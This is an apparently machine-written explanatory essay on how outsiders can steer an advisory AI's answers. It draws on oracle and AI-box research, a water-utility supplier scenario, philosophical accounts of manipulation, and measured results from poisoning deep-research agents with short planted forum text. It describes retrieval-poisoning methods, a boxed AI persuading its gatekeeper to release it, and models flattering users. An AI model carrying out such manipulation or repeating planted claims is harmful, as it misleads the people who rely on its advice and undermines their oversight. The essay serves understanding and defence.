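# How outside parties can manipulate people through an advisory AI's answers

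## Advice-only systems, their gatekeepers, and the strangers whose text they read

An advice-only system is an artificial intelligence (AI) that affects the world only through the answers it gives to people, who then decide what to do. The older literature calls such a system an oracle. Safety researchers proposed oracles as a way to get useful work out of a machine that might be far more intelligent than its makers and might not share their aims. Ordinary chatbots now fill much the same role for people who ask them which car to buy or whether a contract clause is normal, although many of these systems can also run code and carry out tasks on their own.

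People act on advice, so anyone who can shape the advice can influence what people do. Early writers on oracle AIs worried that the machine itself would shape its advice this way. Current systems read web pages, files and saved notes before they answer, so strangers who write some of that material could also shape the advice.

### The box and the gatekeeper

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. They concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gave a shorter version of the argument, in which the machine sits in a shielded cage with no arms, no motors and nothing it could use to build things. Wary developers could bury the cage in a concrete bunker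 and pack explosives around it. The only open connection is a text channel to the gatekeeper, the person who decides whether the system's answers have any effect on the world.

Armstrong thought the box was worth building even though it would be imperfect, because good physical barriers would leave the AI no way to escape except through talk. An oracle could also be acceptable to people with different goals. A libertarian and a communist who each built a free-acting AI would want to give it different values, and each would consider the other's AI unsafe, but both could accept the same oracle, one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong took this as a sign that a safe oracle is much easier to specify, since a full description of any group's values would be very long. He was cautious about the comparison, and later in the paper he found it difficult to define even "staying in"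 the box, since waste heat is allowed to leave but a laser beam is not.

Physical containment doesn't protect the gatekeeper from manipulation, because an oracle is only useful if its answers leave the box. Armstrong called social engineering the oracle's "most dangerous tool", meaning that it could get its way by exploiting people's hopes and weaknesses. He argued that a fast machine could research every reply thoroughly without a noticeable delay, and that copies with different training could work together like a committee of expert persuaders. Such a system could offer an end to poverty or disease, so a generous gatekeeper would be as exposed as a greedy one. It could also hand over brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or become so useful that nobody dared to switch it off. Armstrong considered limiting replies to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", alongside other precautions such as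 comparing several oracles. He thought short replies would slow a campaign of persuasion, but that their content could still push people in a chosen direction.

The usual answer to such worries is that a person can always ignore advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, put that answer into a mathematical model and found it weak. The model tracks a number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the share of a person's behaviour that currently follows the advice. The next state of the world comes from a mixture:

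$$x_{t+1} \sim (1-\varepsilon_t)\,T_0 + \varepsilon_t\,D$$

Here $T_0$ stands for what happens when the person does what they would have done anyway, and $D$ for what happens when they do as the message directs. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the system is a perfectly boxed oracle. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it is an agent that acts through a human being. The share also moves with use:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

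Reliance fades at rate $\delta$, and each message increases it by $\eta$, scaled by how much further reliance can rise. Oberman gives the everyday example of a driver who asks for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver follows every turn and could not reconstruct the route alone.

Oberman then supposed that the system is rewarded with its user's approval, and that people who rely on it approve more readily. Building reliance lowers approval a little now and raises it somewhat in every later round, so it is worth doing only if the relationship lasts. In one worked example, the best strategy builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen, with the same rewards in both. So even if a check at launch shows that no single answer can do much harm, later conversation changes how much harm an answer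 can do. The model is deliberately oversimplified, and it leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan. Still, it gives a precise reason why being free to ignore any one answer protects people poorly over a long relationship.

### The AI-box role-plays

The best-known test of whether a gatekeeper can keep refusing to release an AI is a game that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described in *The AI-Box Experiment* (2002). People had been telling him that they could simply refuse to release a boxed machine, whatever it wrote to them. He played the machine and a doubter played the gatekeeper, in a private text chat of at least two hours. He offered to pay the first gatekeeper $10 and the second $20 if they kept him in, but both let him out. He could not bribe them with anything real, and a release won by a verbal trick did not count. In three later games for larger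 stakes, one gatekeeper released him and two refused, which gives the three successes in five attempts that Armstrong cited.

This is weak evidence. One man did all the persuading, the players agreed never to reveal what they said to each other, and a gatekeeper who gave in lost some money but harmed nobody. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The games count against the belief that firmly resolving in advance not to give in is always enough, but they don't show how often it fails.

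All of this work treats the AI itself as the threat, even when it discusses inputs. When Armstrong considered restricting what goes into the oracle, he worried about how much a superintelligence could deduce about its captors from their questions. Yudkowsky's rules mention an internet connection that only fetches pages and treat it as an obvious way for a real AI to escape, since even a page request sends something out. Neither author considered who had written the pages the AI would read.

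Recent work has mostly kept the same focus on the adviser itself as the manipulator. Oberman's *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats the 2012 point that isolation guarantees little if the oracle's aims conflict with those of its users, and adds that advice can change the outcome it was meant to inform. LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI systems meant to be safe by design, announced an attempt to remove the aims altogether in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give the technical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They would train a system to estimate probabilities from a fixed body of data and never reward it for what happens after people read its estimates, so it should have no stake in the outcome.

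Part of their design is relevant to deceptive documents. Before training, it turns most source texts into records of who claimed what, so a sentence on a website counts as evidence that somebody wrote it, not that it is true. But their safety argument covers only dangers that arise inside the predictor. It requires data that nobody has adversarially curated, and it leaves prompt injection, an attack through the text a system receives, to future work. An honest predictor could therefore satisfy every condition in the argument and still face prompt injection as soon as it is deployed.

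### How a stranger's text gets into an answer

A language model learns from a large body of text during training, but once training ends, it needs new material to answer a question about last week or about a company's own records. Retrieval supplies this material. The model or the software around it turns the question into one or more searches, and a search engine returns a list of pages. The software copies passages from some of those pages into the model's input, next to the question, and the model writes its answer from the whole input. Retrieval from files works in much the same way, with a search over a shared drive or mailbox instead of the web. Some systems also save notes from earlier conversations and load them later, so a passage read in March can affect an answer in June.

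*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reduces this to a procedure with three inputs:

$$\text{result} = \text{INFER}(\text{prompt}, \text{context}, \text{model})$$

The operator, the person or organisation that relies on the answer, types the prompt into a model that a developer has trained. Fetched material enters through the context. In this scheme, the attacker may be the user or a third party. The scheme also uses $\phi$ for the test of whether an answer is correct, useful and harmless. Nobody can implement this test, so any practical check on an answer has to be weaker.

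An outsider, meaning a third party who controls neither the system nor its operator, can change the system's answer by changing a page it reads. The outsider needs no password and may never learn who read the answer. Security researchers call an attack indirect prompt injection when it comes through material the system reads rather than words its user types.

A model can reason soundly and still reach false conclusions if its evidence is false. The experiments in *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) used a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts and the links between them. The model decided to query the database, the software returned false entries through its normal channel, and the model drew false conclusions from them. In one of the paper's cases, a single false record of a data feed makes an organisation appear to comply with a monitoring rule when no monitoring takes place.

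The BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed in early 2026 how little work this can take on the open web. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, quotes his account. Germain spent twenty minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a made-up championship. Within a day, Google's Gemini app, the AI summaries at the top of Google Search and ChatGPT repeated the ranking; Anthropic's Claude did not. Gizmodo later found that Google's summary had stopped naming him. Despite the post's title, the speed suggests that the systems retrieved the page rather than trained on it, since developers do not normally retrain their models overnight. The test was also an easy one, because probably nobody else had written on the subject.

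### A water utility chooses a supplier

Suppose a city water utility has to replace its control system, the computers and software that run its pumps and dose its chlorine. Three suppliers, A, B and C, have made offers, and the utility's staff ask an advice-only system which one to choose. The utility is the operator, and its board, which makes the decision, is the gatekeeper. Nothing in the advice-only system's training or standing instructions favours any supplier.

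Meanwhile, an agent of C has posted text meant to tilt the system's answer towards C on a public forum where control engineers trade experience and anybody can register. This planted content could be an invented report that A's controllers failed at another plant, a one-sided case for C made up entirely of true statements, or text aimed at the system that no engineer would bother to read. The system searches, finds the forum thread among the suppliers' brochures and copies part of it into its input. It recommends C and gives reasons. The staff pass the recommendation to the board, which then votes.

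The agent of C never touched the system or spoke to a board member. The post affected the answer only because the search returned the thread. The old precautions were all in place. The system could not open a valve, people made the decision, and they could take as long as they liked. Limiting the system to Armstrong's short replies would not have helped either, because the agent only wanted the one-letter answer "C".

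The board is also easier to persuade than Yudkowsky's gatekeepers were. A player in his game started from "no" and could win by sticking to it, but the board has to pick somebody. If it leans slightly towards A, an answer that makes it lean slightly towards C is enough, and no one on the board need feel that anything unusual has happened. If the system has given sensible advice on pipes and pumps for two years, the board will follow it more readily, and the agent of C benefits from trust that the system earned. In Oberman's terms, $\varepsilon$ is high. His bound on what a person can lose rises with $\varepsilon$ and allows for the worst possible messages, whoever writes them.

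The board can defend itself by checking the answer before it votes. Staff can open the forum thread, telephone the plant where A's controllers supposedly failed, or pay an outside engineer for an opinion. These checks take time, and they work only if the people doing them can tell a corrupted recommendation from a good one. That may be hard, because a control system may run for years before its faults show.

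The system in this example is honest, but somebody has deceived it. The oracle literature describes the fear of a machine that deceives on purpose. Either system could give the same board the same recommendation with the same reasons, which raises the question of whether the honest one is as dangerous.

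## What counts as manipulation when the adviser only passes it on

The board may have voted for supplier C because an agent of C wanted it to, even though nothing in the utility's system favoured C. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, so they can also disagree about whether anyone manipulated the board and, if so, who. The answer depends partly on what the system passed on.

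### Three kinds of relayed influence

An outsider can get an adviser to relay persuasion aimed at the reader, which appeals to their feelings or loyalties and tells them little about the choice. C's agent might post a vivid account of a water scare that ended several board members' careers, and hint that cautious boards buy from C. The scare may really have happened, but if the system lists it among the risks to consider, the board reads an appeal to its fear in the neutral tone of a technical summary.

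A false claim is a simpler case. If the agent posts the invented report that A's controllers failed, the system presents the failure as a finding, and correct reasoning from that finding leads the board away from A.

A slanted recommendation can consist entirely of true claims. In the thread, the agent describes three real faults in A's controllers and several real successes of C's, but leaves out C's faults and its expensive maintenance contract. A system that summarises the thread accurately will leave out the same facts. The order of the facts can also slant a recommendation, for example if C's low purchase price comes first and the maintenance contract comes in the last line.

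Text aimed only at the system can produce any of these influences, since it can make the system tell the frightening story, state the falsehood or put C at the top, and the board sees only the resulting answer. Staff can expose the invented failure by calling the other plant. Calls about the slanted thread would confirm every fault in it, because the faults are real, so staff would have to notice what the thread left out. The frightening story may contain no disputed facts.

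### Lying, deceiving and misleading

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition of lying with four conditions. The liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not be false, and a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. C's agent meets all four conditions by inventing the failure for the forum's readers, since a person can lie to a general audience. The system that repeats the invention does not lie, because it does not believe the report to be false. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs, but even if the system has them, it has no reason here to think the report false.

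The addressee condition gives an odd result if the agent writes only for the machine. On the traditional definition, nobody can lie to something they take to be a robot, although people can lie to other people through one, as when someone types false answers into a cash machine. The encyclopedia also describes two men who know the FBI is listening to their phone call. One tells the other a false meeting time to fool the listeners. He is trying to deceive the FBI, but he isn't lying to it, because he is addressing somebody else. Similarly, C's agent may be trying to deceive the board without lying to it when the text addresses the system and the board reads only what the system produces from it.

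Deception does not require a false statement either. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that he has been ill for two weeks, but she went out with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, a true statement meant to leave the listener with a false belief. The slanted thread is a palter if the agent wants readers to conclude that C's controllers have no faults. If the agent only hopes that nobody will think about the maintenance contract, it is less clear whether the thread is deceptive. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted preventing someone from acquiring a true belief as deception, while other philosophers call it keeping a person in the dark.

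Many philosophers hold that deceiving, like lying, has to be intentional, and use "mislead" for causing a false belief whether or not anyone meant to. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* also separates misleading from deceiving, and defines deception roughly as intentionally causing false beliefs. In these terms, C's agent deceives the board and the system misleads it.

It matters whether the system attributes a claim to its source. "A's controllers failed at another plant" is false, but "a forum user reports that A's controllers failed" is true, and the board can learn from it where to look. Bengio and colleagues rely on the same distinction in their treatment of training texts. Attribution helps less with the slanted thread, because each claim in it was already true.

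### Does a sincere relay manipulate anyone?

Deception is only one way to manipulate a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with ten everyday tactics, including charm, guilt trips and nagging. Many of them need no false statement. It sorts most theories into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. To apply these theories to the utility, we define a sincere relay as a system that has no stake in the decision and repeats a claim because the material it has read supports it.

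Few tactics literally bypass reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, so defenders of this approach often look for influence that escapes conscious attention. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in their decision-making. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. They treat planting false beliefs as a special case. C's agent fits this account well if the board has no idea that C influenced the answer. The system doesn't fit it, because it doesn't intend to influence the vote. But it can still make the agent's influence harder to find, for instance by giving an answer without sources.

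Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that people often accept testimony because they think the source is credible, without consciously weighing what it says, and that this is not normally manipulation. So if a utility board accepts an adviser's recommendation this way, its lack of deliberation doesn't show that anybody manipulated it. Klenk also objects to defining manipulation as necessarily hidden. The smell of fresh cookies in a house may sway buyers even if they know exactly why the estate agent put it there. He adds that such a definition invites people to tell victims to get better at spotting manipulation, when regulating the manipulator would be more appropriate. That worry is fair for a utility board, which would have to detect an outsider's influence in an answer from its own software.

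Trickery accounts cover all three kinds of relayed influence more neatly. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), an early version, describes a manipulator as someone who tries to give another person beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulator considers less than ideal for that person. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. The invented failure, the frightening story and the slanted thread cause these three faults respectively. Because this test depends on the manipulator's own view of the fault, an adviser that passes them on sincerely manipulates nobody. Other philosophers ask whether the belief really is faulty, whatever the influencer thinks. Their test brings sincere relaying closer to manipulation, because the board ends up with a false belief whether or not the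 adviser is sincere. But Jason Hanna, who argues for this objective test, still describes manipulation as the intentional use of nonrational means.

Pressure attaches a bad consequence to refusing without removing the choice. In an example from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient agrees to take a drug mainly because the doctor will be upset otherwise. C could threaten to stop servicing the utility's existing pumps, and the system could report the threat accurately. C would then be applying the pressure, and the system would only be passing the threat on. If C's agent made the threat up, the case would count as trickery instead.

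The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses the philosopher Joel Rudinow's case of a human relay. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him, takes him to the hospital and asks the psychiatrist to admit him. She sees through the act, but hospital rules require her to grant an officer's request. The man has manipulated both of them, while the officer who passed on his story has manipulated nobody. A board could be in the psychiatrist's position if its purchasing rules required it to follow the system's recommendation unless it could document an error. Members who suspected the answer but couldn't document an error would still have to vote for C.

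All of these accounts can place the intention with C's agent. Klenk instead tests for indifference rather than an intention to trick. On his view, influence is manipulative when it aims at some effect and a wish to show people good reasons doesn't explain the choice of means. A website owner may let software try many designs and keep whichever sells most. If that design is manipulative, the owner has acted manipulatively without planning any trick. Purely accidental influence doesn't count, so a sincere relay with no goal for the board's vote still isn't manipulative.

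But it passes only while it selects material for its relevance. Klenk argues that people use a recommender system manipulatively when they set it to show whatever holds attention, and that one might say the system itself functions manipulatively. In *Rethinking Manipulation* he applies the same test to people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. If the utility's search tool favoured threads that kept readers clicking, the agent's post could have reached the board for a reason unrelated to the merits of pumps.

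Another option in the encyclopedia is to attribute an algorithm's manipulativeness to a designer who took too little care to prevent it. The developer of the utility's system might then be at fault for letting it present posts from an open forum as fact, but that would be negligence, not a plan to sell C's controllers. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes the possible notions of manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Here C's agent has the incentive and the intent and hides both, and the utility is harmed. If the adviser were a model trained to steer its users, the incentive could come from the adviser itself.

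A reader can't see any of this in the text of an answer. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. A reader has to know who said it and why to tell the difference, and a board reading a summary of a forum thread usually doesn't know either of those things.

### Which questions a source is entitled to settle

Security researchers have the same trouble with wording. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines prompt injection as text that overrides an instruction from the application or its user. Its ranking of authority, which summarises AI companies' documents, gives retrieved documents and web pages none, however commanding their language. The definition of prompt injection covers a planted order to recommend C but not the invented failure, which contains no orders and leaves the system doing the job the utility gave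 it.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines injection by source authority. Planted content is an injection, whatever its wording, if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. In the paper's main example, a user asks an AI agent to resolve a dispute over a damaged item and names the shop platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence. The buyer could demand the larger sum, or misstate the refund policy, the consequences of paying less, the amounts the software accepts, the meaning of the figure on the screen, or the authorised total. All six are injections because the buyer has no authority to set the refund, although only the demand needs to look like an instruction.

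Now suppose the user asks only why the buyer wants a refund. The false story about damage may be worded the same as before, but it now comes from the source the user chose for that answer. Zhang and colleagues call a false claim of this sort misinformation.

Authority in this sense is narrower than trust. C's technical manual may be the best source on C's voltages but have no authority on whether the utility should buy from C. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) similarly argues that even when a system's policy marks a source as trusted, the user's task and the policy still limit what instructions the source may give.

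An injection in this sense often leaves a detectable conflict. For example, the agent handling the refund can compare the buyer's figure with the order record. Misinformation is harder to catch because it comes from the source a careful reader would check. Suppose the utility asks how often C's controllers have failed at a certain plant, and the system reads the plant's incident log. If an employee paid by C has deleted two failures from the log, the answer will still match the log. To find the failures, staff would need independent evidence, such as repair invoices, an inspector's report or an account from someone who was on shift.

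Screening the text is little help. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a detector trained to find instructions in retrieved material that conflict with the user's question. Its developers also tested it on planted passages that contained false information but no instructions, such as one with the wrong number of episodes in a television season. The underlying model scored 14.3% on these before the training and 0.7% after it. The developers think the training made the model better at spotting instructions but less likely to flag text that merely seemed odd, and they stress that it cannot check facts.

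An outsider can also fake a source's authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. If the approval is real, the request is proper, and a system that ignored it would be failing at its job. They judge such cases by contextual integrity, a theory of privacy which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. These norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and under what conditions it may pass. An attacker can misrepresent any of these, and the system may have no evidence of the deception. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed rule can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests.

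Zhang and colleagues also wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, with only one email in each pair claiming an authority the user had not granted. Two detectors from Meta scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is guessing. This supports the researchers' view that wording is a poor guide, but it also shows how much the boundary they draw depends on knowing who holds the authority. In their benchmark, they include that information in each user request. Even so, two reviewers of 111 draft cases agreed less often on the condition about authority (84.7%) than on the other two (92.8% and 98.2%).

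The utility's question, "which supplier should we choose?", is harder still because no record settles it and only the board is entitled to decide. Read broadly, the definition would count every sales brochure and every engineer's recommendation as an injection, since each tries to influence a decision that its author cannot make. The benchmark avoids this by requiring a fixed decision, or a record or procedure that resolves it, and a specific harm from accepting the planted content. A board can get closer to those conditions by dividing its question. Plants that use A's controllers can report on the controllers' failures, the signed offers settle the prices, and the draft contracts settle the maintenance terms, which leaves the forum as an authority only on what its members have written.

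### Influences that are easy to confuse with planted content

A language model can state that A's controllers failed when no document reports this. Researchers call this hallucination, and it involves no outsider or intent. The board may not see any difference between a hallucinated claim and a planted one in the answer, but searching for the source will often reveal it. A planted claim can look better supported because it has a source page, which an invented claim usually lacks.

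A model may also flatter the staff, praising C because they have hinted that they like it and because its training rewarded answers that people enjoyed. The influence then comes from the training and the staff's own opinion, so no outsider has to write anything. This could still count as manipulation on Klenk's view, since the answer results from a tendency to seek approval rather than to give good reasons.

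Readers of a labelled advertisement know who is speaking and what the speaker wants. This removes much of the concealment that Susser and colleagues object to, but philosophers still disagree about advertising that works mostly by association and gives little information. Beauchamp and Roger Crisp think it can manipulate people, while Robert Arrington replies that advertising very seldom does. The advisory software can accidentally undo the disclosure by copying the advertisement's text without its label. The board then reads an undisclosed advertisement, even though C disclosed everything.

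Honest advocates offer reasons that they believe and that the listener can examine. C's sales engineer may argue hard for C and leave A's case to A's engineer, and everyone at the meeting will know she isn't a neutral expert. According to the philosopher Claudia Mills, advocacy becomes manipulation when a speaker presents reasons as good while knowing that they are bad.

### Four hard cases

C publishes a brochure that is accurate but lists only strengths. Readers expect brochures to be one-sided, so they make allowances. The brochure becomes a palter, a true statement meant to mislead, if C chose the wording to suggest that its controllers need no maintenance contract. The encyclopedia's article on manipulation allows that even accurate advertising might manipulate through its choice of facts. The risk is greater when the system mixes the brochure with independent reports and writes that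 C "has lower running costs", because the board then has no reason to make allowances. C may have slanted the recommendation without trying to deceive anybody.

Next, an engineer whose plant uses C's controllers posts a favourable review. Every word is true and she means it, but she doesn't mention that C paid her. She may still have deceived readers about her independence, and they will give her praise more weight than they would if they knew about the payment. This is hidden influence in Susser and colleagues' sense if she or C meant to exploit that trust. It fits neither side of Zhang and colleagues' boundary well, since she is entitled to report how the controllers run at her plant and her report is correct. Checking her claims about the controllers would turn up nothing wrong, so somebody would have to find out about the payment.

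A summary can present a joke as fact. Suppose an engineer jokes on a forum that A's controller once dosed the staff coffee machine with chlorine, and everyone there laughs. The system then reports a dosing incident to the board. The board now believes something false, but nobody manipulated it, and the engineer did not lie, because he never meant anyone to believe him. We would judge him differently if he knew that such systems take jokes literally and hoped this one would. On the traditional definition, a joke told so that its audience will believe it is a lie, though he could easily claim that he was only joking.

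In the last case, an engineer writes a sincere post blaming A's controllers for a failure that a faulty sensor caused. She has not lied, and on most definitions she has not deceived anyone, but the board is no better off than if C's agent had invented the story. Suppose the agent then finds her post and works to bring it to the top of search results. On one definition in the encyclopedia's article on lying, he deceives nobody, because a deceiver has to produce the misleading evidence. A person can deceive a reader by writing a false book about vampires, but not by getting them to read someone else's. On Noggle's account the agent manipulates the board if he knows about the sensor, and on Klenk's he may do so even if he never bothered to find out.

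## How planted content reaches an answer, and how often it succeeds

The forum post by C's agent can affect the board's vote only if the utility's system finds the thread, keeps the relevant part and uses it in the answer. The agent controls none of these steps, and any of them can fail.

### From a forum post to a line in the answer

Suppose the post contains one planted sentence claiming that A's controllers failed at another plant. An engineer who reads it on the forum can also see who wrote it and when, whether the account is new, and whether anyone has replied that the story is nonsense. These cues help her decide how much to believe it, but most of them are lost before the board reads anything.

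The first cues to a source's reliability are lost during the search. Each search result comes with an extract of about 25 words from the page, and sometimes the system reads nothing else. Reddit, for example, blocks simple programs from downloading its threads, so a research tool that finds a Reddit link may have only the extract. If the planted sentence is in the extract, the tool reads it without the author's history or the sceptical replies.

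The software then cuts the fetched material down to a size the model can use. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes how three research tools with public code do this. Co-STORM, which stages a discussion between several AI agents, joins all the text from a page into one string and reads up to 1,000 words of it for each turn. STORM researches a question from three perspectives and keeps up to 4,000 words. OmniThink splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and, for each section of its report, keeps the three pieces closest in meaning to the section's subject. None of these rules takes reliability into account, so a tool could leave out a reply from someone who works at the plant and remembers no failure.

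Next, the model combines passages from different sources, which can turn one person's remark into several people's experience. In one of the paper's examples, the planted text is a first-person comment from someone who found a supplement disappointing and switched to a fictitious one. Co-STORM's report combined the comment with a figure of 19% for dissatisfied users and added that some of them had switched. A reader could easily mistake that for a survey result.

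Finally, the system words the answer and adds citations. For a question about Mexican food near Austin, OmniThink began its report with an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, and praised its tacos. The two citations after the passage led to the websites of two real restaurants, while the altered Reddit thread came third in the list of references. Anyone who followed those two citations would probably have found no mention of Sol Azteca. On the same question, Co-STORM did better by citing the altered thread in the right place. But it still called the restaurant "highly recommended" without telling readers that the recommendation came from one stranger's comment on a forum.

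Several chatbots repeated BBC journalist Thomas Germain's made-up claim to a hot-dog-eating title. He described the same loss in a Scientific American podcast interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He said that people who find the claim through an ordinary search land on his own website and can guess that he may be biased, but in an AI answer the claim seems to come from Google or OpenAI. He added that some answers link to pages that don't contain the information.

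### Exposure, citation and mention

To find out where attacks fail, Zhang and colleagues recorded three events in each run. Exposure means the search returns the altered page and the system receives the planted text. Citation means the report lists the altered page as a source. Mention means the report names whatever the outsider wants to promote. A report can cite the page for a harmless fact without mentioning the product.

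In these experiments, no report named the product without exposure. The chance of a mention is therefore a product of two numbers:

$$\Pr[\text{mention}] = \Pr[\text{exposure}] \times \Pr[\text{mention} \mid \text{exposure}]$$

When the researchers altered one page per topic, STORM received the planted text in 76.2% of runs and named the product in 48.6% of those, so about 37% of all its reports contained a mention ($0.762 \times 0.486 \approx 0.37$). How often the system receives the text depends mostly on the search engine and on which other pages exist, and how often it then names the product depends on how it selects passages and writes.

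The identity is this simple only because the promoted products were inventions that no system would name by chance. Supplier C exists, and the utility's system might recommend it without ever finding the thread. That adds a term:

$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E]\,\Pr[M \mid E] + (1-\Pr[E])\,\Pr[M \mid \text{no } E]$$

Here $E$ is exposure and $M$ is a recommendation of C. Suppose the system would recommend C in 20% of runs without the post, and that STORM's figures hold when the post gets through. The system then recommends C in about 42% of runs, with about 22 of those percentage points due to the post. The board sees only one answer, so if it recommends C, the board can't tell whether the post caused the recommendation.

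### Thirteen words on one page

The 176 questions in the test covered 11 topics on which people often ask strangers for advice, such as antivirus software, brunch in Detroit, dating after divorce and which cryptocurrency to buy. The researchers wanted topics where someone could gain from manipulating the answers, so the questions don't represent what people ask in general. They first ran every question through the three tools without interfering. Between 17% and 23% of the pages that the tools fetched came from platforms where users write the content, and more than half of those pages were from Reddit.

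The same pages also kept coming back. The paper measures this by recurrence, the share of a topic's questions for which a system fetches a given page $u$:

$$\rho(u) = \frac{\text{number of questions for which the system fetches } u}{\text{number of questions in the topic}}$$

OmniThink fetched the same YouTube video for all 11 questions that compared two vacuum cleaners. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 pages that recurred across questions, so editing one of those pages could reach users of both systems. An outsider who targets a recurring page doesn't need to guess how users will phrase their questions.

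For each tool and topic, the researchers took the search extract of the user-written page that the tool had fetched most often and added about 13 words praising an invented product or service. They intercepted the search results before the tool received them, so they put nothing false on the live web.

| One altered page per topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
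| Citation | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Mention | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Mention given exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it received it, because it adds every extract to its notes. But it named the invention in only about half of those runs. The researchers attribute OmniThink's lower rates to its selection of passages by similarity, which sometimes left out the planted text. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but in the results these figures are the share that mention the invention when the tool received the altered page. Across all runs, the tools named the invention in 22–37% of reports, which is still a large share for 13 planted words.

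With three altered pages per topic, the share of reports with a mention rose to 33–46%. When the researchers altered every page from one forum section, STORM's share reached 51.4%, but OmniThink's fell to 20.0%. OmniThink received planted text in 86.4% of those runs but used it in only 23.1% of the runs where it received it. Extra exposure therefore doesn't always lead to more mentions.

Success also depended on the subject. STORM named the invented company whenever it received the text about roadside assistance, but it never named the invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suggest that an unknown towing firm fits naturally into a list of local alternatives, while an unknown coin meets more doubt. On weight-loss supplements, no tool received any planted text, because few user-written pages came up more than once in the searches. The rates for single topics are unreliable, though. On cancelling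 a Comcast internet contract, Co-STORM's mention rate after receiving planted text was 41% in the main test and 72% in a separate test with text of about the same length.

Parts of the study's design favour the attacker. The researchers chose their target pages from the tools' own search logs, whereas an outsider would have to estimate them from ordinary searches. The model that wrote the planted passages also saw 80% of the questions. But the researchers always put the text at the end of the extract or page, where a system is most likely to cut it, and a real attacker could try to get it nearer the top. They didn't test how long such a comment would survive forum moderators, or how long a search engine would take to pick it up.

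### Longer pages and an invented supplement

Thirteen words make up about half of a 25-word extract, so the result might depend on the system seeing little other text. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave the tools whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, and added a planted passage of about 130 words to the end of three threads per topic. The passage made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the tools fetched. In runs where the tools were exposed to the passage, Co-STORM named the invention 52.5% of the time, STORM 40.6% and OmniThink 29.7%. Across all runs, the shares were 18.8%, 30.7% and 18.3%, respectively. Surrounding the passage with genuine discussion weakened the attack but didn't stop it, partly because none of the tools judges one part of a page separately from the rest.

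After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements recognised that somebody was already attacking their forum this way, and they changed their rules. Their complaint led to the supplement study, for which the researchers collected 460 questions from posts in such communities, such as whether to take a compound or whether it is safe. They kept only compounds with little or no authoritative evidence behind them. They ran the questions through Co-STORM with search extracts and tried to get it to recommend a compound that doesn't exist.

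Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 questions (21.5%) and named the invented compound in 46 reports (10%). Exposure was much lower than in the main test because the questions were more varied, so fewer of them led to the same page. When Co-STORM did receive the text, it named the compound 46.5% of the time, close to the earlier figure. The overall rate was therefore lower because searches returned the planted text less often, not because Co-STORM was less likely to repeat claims about medicines. The 10% figure counts mentions, which can be weaker than advice to take the compound. In the example with the 19% figure, the report said only that some users had switched to it.

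### Stronger models and closed systems

All three tools used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to write their reports. A stronger model might give less weight to a restaurant that only one commenter mentions, but it might also summarise the comment more fluently. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger, so its percentages are poor estimates for the systems that most people use at the end of 2026.

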